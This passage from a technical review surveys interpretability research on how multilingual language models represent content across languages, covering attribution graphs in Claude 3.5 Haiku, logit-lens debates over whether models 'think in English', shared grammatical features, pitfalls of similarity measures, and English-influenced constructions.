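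However, a similar arrangement is not enough for transfer. The two clones of English had exactly the same structure, and the balanced model still learned them separately. Further training of Zhou and colleagues' English model would not affect their German one either, because the two models share no weights. For learning in one language to change another, the model has to process both with the same weights and in hidden states that are compatible without rotation.

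## How a model processes the same request in different languages

Researchers usually describe three stages in how a multilingual model processes text. Early layers combine the tokens of a particular language into concepts, middle layers work largely with features that are active in many languages, and late layers choose words in the output language. Comparisons of hidden states show the outline of these stages. *LinguaMap* (2026) tested models on the same exam questions in several languages. The cosine similarity between the English hidden states and those for Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi rose sharply in the early layers, stayed stable in the middle and fell in the final ones. To find out what the model computes at each stage, researchers have to trace individual features and change them.

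### One prompt in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, processed the prompt *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese versions. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the answer.

The researchers built a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features replaces Claude's feed-forward layers. The replacement model only approximates Claude, so an error term accounts for the difference. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affects later features and the next token's score. This produced an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their effects on one another as edges. They removed the features and connections that contributed little and grouped the remaining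 features by meaning. The graph is a hypothesis about how Claude works, and they tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

In the early layers, the model combines tokens into words. The tokenizer splits French *contraire* ("opposite") into several tokens, which together activate features for the idea of an opposite. These features are also active in other languages. Early features at the word for "small" represent its connection with size. At the last token, other early features represent the language. Some of these are active on opening quotation marks in French text, and others at the start of a French document.

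In the middle layers, antonym features become active at the last token. They affect where the model attends, and through attention the information about smallness activates "large" features. Late in the network, these features combine with the language-detection features to activate an output feature for a particular language, such as "big" in Chinese. The connection from the shared features to the output is more direct in English, which acts as a default.

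### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Lindsey and colleagues divided this computation into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and a language, then replaced the features for each part in turn.

| Part | Location of the features | Replacement | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | middle layers, last token | "synonym" for "antonym" | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
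| Operand | early layers, the word for "small" | heat for size | an antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | first few layers, last token | one language's detection features for another's | an antonym of "small" in the new language |

The "synonym" and "heat" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for each language. The language swap also shows that the model can change the language of its answer while still answering the same question.

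The operation swap also reduced the activity of the "large" features and left earlier features unchanged, as the graph predicted. But part of that agreement is automatic, because the researchers fixed the values of the layers before the intervention. They regard Claude's answers as better evidence.

Somewhat similar patterns activate the synonym and antonym features, which makes sense because both kinds of prompt are requests for a word related to an adjective. The features are not opposite directions, even though synonyms and antonyms are opposite relations.

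### What the figures leave unexplained

Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. An active feature can affect the answer too little to survive pruning, so the model may rely on partly different features to answer each prompt, even though most of them are active for all three. The pruning cut-off could also exaggerate the difference, because a feature just above it in French and just below it in Chinese would not count as shared.

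Another possible reason is feature splitting, in which the replacement model represents one mechanism with several narrow features. If one antonym feature were active mainly in French contexts and another in Chinese ones, they would count as different features even if they did the same job. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider their measurements of generalisation a lower bound. But all 27 features came from groups that the researchers had already labelled multilingual, so neither 20/27 nor 10/27 is an estimate of how much of the whole computation the languages share.

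The operation swap began to work only at about four times the features' natural strength, which suggests that the graphs were missing part of the mechanism. Information about antonyms probably also reaches the output through attention or through features that the replacement model missed. The threshold was similar in all three languages, so the missing part probably does not differ greatly between them.

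Attention was a known gap. The original graphs took Claude's attention patterns as given, so they could show that "small" led to "large" but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain these patterns. An attention head, one of several units that carry out attention in a layer, computes a score for each earlier token and copies more information from tokens with high scores. The score depends on the hidden states at the current and the earlier token. Since each state is approximately a sum of features, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

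score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the current token and an earlier token, fᵢ and gⱼ are those features' directions, and W comes from the head's weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend to the earlier token.

For the French prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of attention heads performed the central step from "small" to "large". Their attention scores depended partly on "opposite" features at the last token and on "adjective" features at the earlier one. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, Claude became much less likely to answer *grand* and began to predict *petit* or similar words, such as *peu* ("little") and *faible* ("weak"). Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect. Researchers would need to repeat the test in English and Chinese to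 show that the same heads perform this step in those languages.

The published examples are also a selected sample, because Lindsey and colleagues published the successes and the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a later report from a collaboration of five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings in small open models, and they include a graph of the French prompt in Gemma-2-2B. They caution that each graph shows how a model handled one prompt. Identifying a general algorithm for finding opposites would require comparing many related prompts.

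### From one prompt to whole paragraphs

To see whether sharing extends beyond such examples, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. At each layer, they calculated the overlap between the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

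The features were highly language-specific at the beginning and end of the model and much more language-neutral in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more overlap between languages than a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which pair different scripts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This fits the idea that more capable models have more general representations, but a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of size from other differences, such as training data.

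Jermyn and Gurnee returned to these measurements in September 2025 and found that overlap rises with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might give more opportunities for meaningless overlap, such as features that are briefly active by accident or that track position in the text. Or the model might build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and this representation might be more similar across languages.

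To decide between the two explanations, they compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then only the last sentences. The two sets had similar average lengths, so accidental overlap should have been about the same, but the last sentences usually overlapped more. For unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more. Both results favour the second explanation. With more context, the model represents matching texts more similarly and unrelated texts more differently. The findings, which Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat as preliminary, suggest that tests on isolated words or short sentences may underestimate how much languages share in longer texts.

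### When the content and the output language appear

Researchers can locate the stages more precisely in open models. *Language Defaults Before Content* patched the last token's hidden state from a successful run in one language into an unsuccessful run on the same item in another language, one layer at a time.

For multiple-choice questions about a short passage, a patch at layer 16 of Gemma-3-4B gave 22% accuracy in the weaker language, while a patch at layer 17 gave 71%. Patches from a different question levelled off at about 26%, roughly chance for four options. The state at layer 17 must therefore carry information specific to the question. That information is probably close to the answer itself, because the patched model chose the same option as the successful run 80% of the time.

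The same researchers looked for the layer at which a patch begins to change the output from one non-English language to another. In all three models they tested, this layer came well after the one at which a patch begins to change the content.

| Model | Number of layers | Content first transfers | Specific output language first transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | layer 17 | layer 24 |
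| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | layer 19 | layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The evidence for the last column is weaker. It comes from pairs of closely related languages, and in Gemma the patches switched at most 12% of outputs between Norwegian and Swedish and at most 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. All the patches also changed only the last token, so the jump at layer 17 may mark where the answer reaches that token from earlier ones, rather than where the model computes it.

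The middle layers still carry information about which language the input is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained classifiers to recognise about 200 languages from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B. The average F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.91 at each of the 16 layers. They also computed the average hidden state for European Parliament sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French, separately for each language. In each of the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the others.

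Martins and Dunn conclude that calling any layer language-agnostic is misleading, though they do not rule out shared concepts in the middle layers. Shared concepts can coexist with language-specific information. If a hidden state is the sum of a content part and a language part, a classifier can identify the language perfectly while later layers use the same content from every language. The test is also especially sensitive to language because averaging over thousands of sentences cancels out most of their content and leaves what the sentences of one language have in common.

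Some language information survives the middle layers, and the model uses it in the final layers to produce output in the right language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found that a small set of very frequently active features in the final layers played a large part in determining the output language. These features drew on information from the token embeddings and the early layers. The researchers could change the output language by suppressing the features for one language and activating those for another. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) also places most language-specific processing in the later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neurons specific to one language were most common in layers 24 to 28.

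The boundaries between the stages are not strict. The transcoder researchers found that the model sometimes linked words with the same meaning in its first layer, when the tokenizer had not split them. But the features involved in predicting determiners, such as *the* and *a*, remained largely language-specific throughout, plausibly because the right determiner depends on the language's grammar and has little meaning of its own to share.

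### Shared grammatical features

Grammar is a harder test than vocabulary because its categories do not match neatly across languages. German has three noun genders and Turkish has none, and a noun that is feminine in one language may be masculine in another. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for shared features for categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built to support all 23.

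For each language and category, they trained a probe on hidden states from the middle layer, for example to detect the plural in Italian. They then estimated how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to the probe's decision and kept the 32 most influential. For the same category, different languages shared up to 50% of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models for most categories, so it does not seem to require a balanced training mixture.

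Some overlap could arise because the features respond to grammar in general, but the average overlap across different categories was only 13.9%. It was higher for pairs that often occur in the same word ending, reaching 40.6% for singular and masculine.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64%. The probes therefore rely mostly on a few features common to many languages.

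A probe might still depend on features that the model does not use. The researchers therefore had Llama translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed a single feature, for example to turn the present tense into the past. Changing one feature was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, and it rarely affected other grammatical categories. For some categories a single feature was not enough, and some features that strongly affected the probe had little effect on the translation. As with Claude, the researchers often had to raise activations above their natural range, which sometimes produced nonsense. They also had to adjust the strength of the change for each category and language. The results show that a shared feature can control grammar in several languages, though not necessarily equally well in each.

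### Syntax and the similarity between languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, asked whether sharing depends on how similar two languages are. They tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters on three constructions in a total of 15 languages:

- agreement between subject and verb, as in *The man near the cabinet is* and *The men near the cabinet are*;
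- agreement between a name and a pronoun, as in *Mary lied because she*;
- a missing object, as in *I know what she saw*, where the sentence can end, compared with *I know that she saw*, which needs an object.

For each language, construction and layer, they searched for a single direction that controls the choice. Let b be the hidden state for the sentence with *man*, s the state for the one with *men*, and a a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces b with

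b + (s · a − b · a) a

This gives b the same value as s along the direction a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If b is (5, −2), s is (1, 3) and a is (0, 1), the new state is (5, 3). Training adjusts a until the replacement makes the model predict *are* instead of *is*.

The researchers then used a direction found in one language to intervene in another. Across all four models and all three constructions, this shifted the model's predictions significantly more than in the controls. In one control, they applied the direction to a different construction. In another, they kept the construction but tested whether the direction switched the model between two unrelated words, such as *dog* and *run*, which a direction specific to grammar should not do. The directions also worked with grammatical words that had not appeared in training, so they do more than match a word to its translation.

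Directions transferred better between languages with similar syntax, as measured by a database of grammatical properties. This held for every construction and sentence position the researchers analysed. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. For the missing-object construction, transfer was no stronger within a family than in general. Syntactically similar languages also tend to share more tokens and related words, and the experiment could not separate these influences. Shared tokens cannot fully explain the transfer, though, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

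Boguraev and colleagues expected small models to share more between languages, because they have less capacity to represent each language separately, but found no significant effect of size. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, had more shared features than a smaller model. Boguraev and colleagues measured how well a grammatical direction works in another language, whereas the Haiku comparison measured how many features translated texts activate in common. The four open models also cover only a narrow range of sizes.

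In mGPT, one of the four models, some languages acted as hubs, meaning that directions found in them worked well in other languages and vice versa. How strongly a language acted as a hub correlated with its average syntactic similarity to the other languages (0.59 to 0.85), and less consistently with its amount of training text (about 0.2 for two constructions, but 0.72 for pronouns). Each construction covered only 7 to 13 languages, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

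### A shared signal of problem difficulty

A model can also represent information about a task as a whole in a form shared across languages. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states indicate how difficult a mathematics problem is. They used about 4,000 problems from American school competitions, with difficulty scores based on how often contestants had solved them, and had GPT-5.1 translate the problems into 20 other languages. At every layer of four models, they trained probes on problems in one language to predict difficulty from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They tested each probe on new problems in the same language and in the others.

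The table gives the average of the best rank correlations for each pair of languages. A value of 1 would mean that the probe ranked all the problems correctly by difficulty.

| Model | Layers | Correlation, same language | Correlation, other languages | Best layer, same language | Best layer, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 | 0.783 | 30.1 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 | 0.771 | 22.6 | 9.1 |
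| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 | 0.761 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 | 0.783 | 14.3 | 8.6 |

Probes transferred best from layers between about a quarter and halfway through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, using the layer that was best within a language lowered the correlation in other languages by 0.177. Using the layer that was best for transfer lowered the correlation within a language by only 0.014. These layers therefore contain nearly all the information about difficulty that the late layers do, in a form more consistent across languages.

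Civelli and colleagues interpret this as a shared estimate of difficulty that later layers adapt to each language. The Llama models fit that account well, but in Qwen3-8B even the best layer within a language was only 40% of the way through the network, so the representation they call deep can come before the network's midpoint.

Mathematics may also make transfer look easier than it is in other subjects. Equations and numerals stay largely the same in translation, so a probe could use them to predict difficulty without depending on a shared understanding of the text. The probes also do not show whether the models use the signal. In earlier work on English, Lugoloobi and Russell reduced hallucinations by changing hidden states along a difficulty direction. It is not known whether a direction learned from English problems would have the same effect on answers in Swahili or Japanese.

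## Whether the shared representation is really English

When researchers apply the logit lens to the middle layers of a model such as Llama, the closest word is often English, even if the model is translating French into Chinese. Three explanations compete:

- internal translation: the model converts the prompt into English, works out the answer in English and translates it at the end;
- an English-leaning concept space: the model works with concepts that belong to no language, but their representations lie closer to English words than to others;
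- several latent languages: the model works in whichever languages dominated its training, or in the language of the prompt.

A concept space could preserve distinctions that a model could lose if it translated everything into English, such as the one between German *du* and *Sie*, which both mean "you".

### English words inside Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They studied Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. Its training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that still came to 2.6 billion Chinese tokens. For Chinese, the experiment went as follows:

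1. They chose 139 words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so that they could read the probability of either version directly.
2. They wrote prompts with one obvious next word. A translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives *fleur* and leaves the Chinese blank. A fill-in prompt describes in Chinese something that people grow in gardens and give as a present, and asks for the missing word. A third kind of prompt asks the model to repeat a Chinese word.
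3. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after every layer and applied the logit lens to it.
4. They compared the probabilities of 花 and its English equivalent, *flower*.

On the translation and fill-in prompts, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then fell as the probability of the Chinese word rose, and the Chinese word was more probable in roughly the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and similar for German, French and Russian.

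English was less prominent when the model only had to repeat a word, and for Chinese, the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization plays a part. All the Chinese words they used were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French and 13% of the Russian ones, and English seemed less prominent for languages with more single-token words.

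### Why an English word need not mean translation

These results look like internal translation, but Wendler and colleagues prefer the concept-space explanation. The logit lens scores a word by multiplying the hidden state, entry by entry, with the word's output embedding and adding up the products. Any part of the state at right angles to all the output embeddings has no effect on the scores. To estimate how much of the state does affect them, the researchers calculated what they call token energy:

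energy² = average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens / average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens

Here h is the hidden state, and u and u′ are output embeddings. In the largest model, with 80 layers, the energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the prediction switched from English to Chinese. Therefore, while English was the most probable language, most of the hidden state had little to do with choosing the next word. That part could hold the context, the target language and other information.

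A small example shows how an English word could appear without any translation. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers. The first is the strength of the concept "flower", the second is positive for English and negative for Chinese, and the third holds information that doesn't affect any word's score. The output embedding of *flower* is (3, 1, 0) and that of 花 is (2, −1, 0), so the English word is more strongly linked to the concept. A middle-layer state of (2, 0, 6) is neutral between the languages, yet it gives *flower* a score of 6 and 花 a score of 4. If these are the only candidates, *flower* has a probability of 88%. When later layers change the state to (2, −2, 0), the scores become 4 and 6, and 花 has a probability of 88%.

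Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model's common language consists of concepts biased towards English. The low token energy supports this reading but does not prove it, since a hidden state could contain an English word along with a lot of other information. They also acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the proposed concept space.

### English words in longer texts

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue for a more English-centred view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They applied the logit lens while four models wrote whole sentences. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, *water*, *lake* and *sun* appeared in its middle layers before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Articles such as *le* did not go through an English stage. In a Dutch example, *growing* appeared several tokens before the model wrote the corresponding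 verb, *kweken*.

The researchers then had each model write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the hidden states. Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as Dutch *water*, complicate the count, so the Mandarin figures are the cleanest. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Gemma was trained mainly on English and Aya on 23 languages, so the training mixture plausibly explains the difference between them. It does not explain why English equivalents also appeared more often in Mixtral than in Llama for French and German words, since both models were trained on plenty of text in those languages.

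In a second experiment, Schut and colleagues steered the models towards topics such as animals by adding a direction to the hidden states. Directions from English text worked best, even better than directions from the language the model was writing in. The researchers take this as evidence that the models choose content words in English. But a model that has learned a concept mainly from English text may represent it most clearly when processing English. An English direction would then be a more accurate estimate of a shared direction, and would work better in every language even if the model never translated from English.

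### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model maps different kinds of input into one shared space, in which the dominant language of its training provides the nearest words. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, according to which one region of the brain integrates information from the different senses. The hypothesis makes two testable predictions:

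similarity(text, its translation) > similarity(text, unrelated text)

lens probability(next word in dominant language) > lens probability(next word in input language)

Both predictions should hold in the middle layers. To test the first, the team compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. Sentences were represented more similarly to their translations than to unrelated sentences, and this difference was greatest in the middle layers. To test the second, the team gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. Between layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word.

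Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed the reverse. When it read English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training mixture was relatively balanced, showed no clear intermediate language. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, yet BLOOM still represented translations similarly. Languages can therefore share a representation that does not resemble the words of any one of them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* supports this conclusion with a model that developed shared features without any English in its training. The paper also found that even in the version trained on 90% English, the late layers had no group of English features for some prompts.

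English words also appear when the input is code or an image. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers give *and* a high probability. When LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, processes a plain red image, the token nearest to its internal representation is sometimes *red*. In a test with four colours, the nearest token was the right colour word in up to about 20% of cases. An image contains no words to translate, so it makes more sense to regard the English word as the nearest label for the concept than as a translation.

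Wu and colleagues also showed that these states affect the output. While Llama-3 was completing "4=1+", they added the difference between the English words "two" and "three" to its hidden state. The model wrote 2 instead of 3, then added "+1" to keep the sum correct. At the best strength, this worked for more than 90% of such sums. In another test, they used the difference between "good" and "bad" to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese texts. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, which fits a shared representation better than a specifically English one.

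### Several latent languages

A model's latent language is the language of the words that the lens finds in its middle layers. Some models appear to have more than one. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 with two models for Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on text that was half English and half Japanese. The comparison used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Many of these consist of several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in sequence.

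When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or filled in gaps in Japanese, English almost disappeared from its middle layers. When it wrote French, English was more probable than Japanese, and when it wrote Chinese, Japanese was more probable than English. The latent language therefore seems to be the one more closely related to the output language, or the one that shares more vocabulary with it. Swallow did not fit this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues could not explain why.

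*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) examined Aya-23-8B, which has a broader mixture of languages, on 54 translation tasks involving 13 languages. When the model translated English into Chinese, Japanese words appeared in layers 20 to 27, although English was still the strongest language. This is weak evidence that English acts as a pivot, because English was also the source language. Across all the tasks, the output language had more influence than the input language, significantly changing the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages, compared with 7 for the input language.

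The Japanese words also call for some caution because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. For this reason, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) counts only English and non-English tokens. Trinley and colleagues used a word list designed to limit this overlap, but the list cannot show which language a shared character belongs to inside the model.

| Model | Main languages in training | Latent language |
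|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English |
| Baichuan-2 | Chinese | Chinese |
| Swallow | English, then mainly Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | English and Japanese equally | Japanese or English, depending on the output |
| Aya-23-8B | 23 languages | English strongest, with several others |
| BLOOM | 46 languages | none clear |

The latent language broadly follows the mix of languages in the training data, so an English pivot cannot be a general property of multilingual models. These experiments show only which words lie closest to the hidden states, so they do not establish that any of the models computes in its latent language.

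Anthropic's antonym experiment supports an intermediate position, in which English can be the default output of a computation that is not itself in English. The features were multilingual but connected more directly to English output, which would explain why English words appear in the lens. The lens skips the remaining layers, including those in which language features steer the answer towards French or Chinese, so only the direct connections affect which words it shows.

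### Larger models and separate languages

If all languages went through the same English process, a model should give the same answer in each. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested this with multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages, using three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They measured consistency by comparing how a model ranked the options in different languages, and measured positive transfer as

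transfer from A to B = questions answered correctly in both A and B / questions answered correctly in A

On the reading-comprehension questions, the smallest Qwen model had a transfer rate of 60%, averaged over all pairs of languages. If its answers in different languages had been unrelated, the rate would have been 52%, the same as its average accuracy. A correct answer in one language was therefore only a weak sign that the model would be right in another. Larger models were more accurate but only slightly more consistent.

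Lim and colleagues then used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of answer options in the prompt's language with those of their English translations. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English options were more probable. In Gemma 2 27B, the options in the prompt's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards. The larger models' hidden states also formed more distinct groups by language. The researchers suggest that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve information separately in each language.

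Models tended to be less accurate and less consistent in languages where they favoured English less, but the strength of this relationship varied. For reading comprehension, the correlation with consistency was −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model and zero in the largest. On a test of common sense in 10 languages, it was about −0.9 in all three models.

Lim and colleagues tested for a causal effect by calculating the average difference between the hidden states for English questions and their translations, then adding it to the hidden states while the model answered in other languages. This made Gemma 2 2B's answers more accurate and more consistent with its English ones. It helped larger models less, and sometimes made Qwen 2.5 32B more consistent but less accurate. The results show that a small model can benefit from a shift towards English, but not that the shared space is English, because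 the same shift could move the hidden states to where the model's knowledge is most reliable.

The trend with size seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model. But larger models may represent both content and language in more detail. If so, greater separation by language would not imply that less content is shared.

### How the measures can mislead

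Much of this debate depends on the logit lens, and different versions of it give different results. The tuned lens is a variant that trains a correction for each layer so that the hidden state predicts the model's final output as well as possible. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compares the two on tasks in which English was neither the source nor the target language. The logit lens gave more probability to English, while the tuned lens gave more to the languages of the task. However, the tuned lens may have hidden English that was present in the intermediate layers. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because a correction that learns to predict the final Chinese word would also learn to turn an intermediate English word into Chinese.

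Activation patching provides a check that does not depend on either lens. *Language Defaults Before Content* uses both patching and the ordinary lens on the same prompts. When the model translated English into Norwegian, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by the end. When it translated into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 10% or less until layer 24. The patching results mostly agreed. A default to English and other well-resourced languages in the Latin alphabet appeared first, and the target language appeared later. This makes it less likely that the English default is only an artefact of the lens, though English was also the source language in these prompts.

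Measures of similarity have a different weakness, which comes from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's hidden states to cluster around a few directions instead of spreading out evenly. For example, the unrelated states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. If the model adds (10, 10) to every state, they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their cosine similarity rises to 220/221, or about 0.995. By this measure they are now almost identical, although the difference between them has not changed.

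Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that this is common in practice. In the layers with the most sharing, random pairs of hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.99. They compared four measures of sharing in 21 models from five families. To see which measures predicted transfer, they fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages.

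| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation with transfer | Significant within families |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | the pattern of similarities among sentences in each language | 0.14 | no |
| GMM dominance | whether tokens fit another language's cluster better than their own | 0.52 | no |
| ANC | each neuron's activity on sentences and their translations | 0.84 | no |
| ILO | the languages of each token's nearest neighbours | 0.90 | yes |

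GMM dominance failed because its first step can discard the information about language. That step reduces the hidden states to the directions that account for 98% of their variation. In every model with a high score, it kept just two directions out of a thousand or more. Probes restricted to these two directions identified a token's language no better than chance, while probes given the discarded directions were right 96% to 99% of the time. The high scores therefore did not show that the models lacked information about language.

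The same measure failed to detect sharing in XGLM, a multilingual model whose variation is spread over thousands of directions. XGLM scored 0.03, the same as OPT, a model trained almost entirely on English. Yet XGLM's average transfer score was 0.55, compared with 0.41 for OPT and 0.60 for a BLOOM model of similar size.

ILO avoids the reduction step. It finds the five tokens nearest to each token in the full space of hidden states, then combines how often these come from other languages with how many languages appear among them. Holmström and colleagues recommend it as the main measure but do not claim it has been proved valid. The correlation could reflect a common cause such as more varied training data, and all ten languages they tested have plenty of text. ILO also treats every language equally, so a high score cannot show whether English has a special role.

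These findings affect how to interpret the trend with model size. Lim and colleagues illustrated the separation of languages by plotting the two main directions of variation. Such plots can show that language accounts for much of the variation, but not how much content the languages share in the remaining directions. Holmström and colleagues report that sharing increases with size within most model families. In BLOOM, for example, ILO rose from 0.25 with 560 million parameters to 0.40 with 7.1 billion. This does not directly refute Lim and colleagues' result, because the two groups studied different models.

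### English habits in other languages

Some models translate into English in their visible output. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that could use a translation tool, and found that they often translated a task into English and planned in English. When outputs of similar length were compared, removing the tool made results less consistent across languages for the three models that relied on English most, but not for the fourth. Before this adjustment for length, removing the tool had seemed to improve results. Telling the agents to reason in the language of the task had almost no effect, and two models complied less than 1% of the time. This is direct evidence of a preference for English, but a visible plan in English does not show how the hidden states represent concepts.

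English can also influence a sentence with no English words in it. French speakers say *Je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello", whereas a word-for-word version of the English would be *Je joue le violoncelle*. In *I play of the cello* (2026), Nakai, Hsu and colleagues built a test called CALQUE from 5,583 pairs of such sentences in seven languages. In each pair, one sentence uses the construction native to the language and the other borrows a foreign one. Native speakers confirmed which they preferred. The researchers then scored both sentences with 39 models:

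score = (log probability of the sentence − log probability from word frequencies alone) / number of tokens

Correcting for word frequency and length keeps a sentence from scoring higher just because it is short or contains common words. A model fails on a pair if it gives the borrowed construction the higher score. The table shows the failure rates of three of the models; guessing would give 50%.

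| Model | English | French | German | Swedish | Chinese | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 5% | 19% | 38% | 43% | 37% | 46% | 57% |
| Apertus 70B | 8% | 16% | 34% | 42% | 45% | 50% | 61% |
| Swallow 13B | 6% | 29% | 66% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 73% |

All 28 models that Nakai and colleagues class as English-centric preferred *Eu lavei meu rosto* ("I washed my face") to the more natural Portuguese *Eu lavei o rosto* ("I washed the face"). Swallow's additional training seems to have helped in Japanese, where the model had the lowest failure rate of all 39. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

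Models might do worse outside English simply because they are less proficient in other languages. To control for this, the team compared native Japanese sentences with ones that borrowed constructions from English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese or Chinese. Models were worse at rejecting constructions borrowed from English than those from the other languages, which points to a specific influence of English.

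This influence is hard to explain by word-for-word translation inside the model. Schut and colleagues found that in Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs often had an English stage but articles and prepositions rarely did, and CALQUE's contrasts often depend on these small words. The model may instead learn grammatical patterns mainly from English and apply them to other languages. The influence may also come from the training text. Text on the web includes many translations from English, some of them too literal, so a model could learn English-sounding Portuguese from Portuguese text alone. Nakai and colleagues could not separate the effect of these translations from that of the model's own generalisation.

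## How facts and skills learned in one language reach others

English grammar can influence a model's Portuguese, yet the model may fail to recall a fact it learned from English text when asked in Portuguese. Reasoning transfers between languages much better than facts do, and skills learned through task training transfer better than facts but less well than reasoning.

### Facts that one language records

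The German voice of Brad Pitt is the actor Tobias Meister. German web pages mention this often, and pages in other languages rarely do. If a model can name Meister in Korean, it has probably transferred the fact from German, but it might also have read it in Korean. To separate the two cases, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, used Wikipedia as a guide to which languages record a fact:

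1. They selected articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year.
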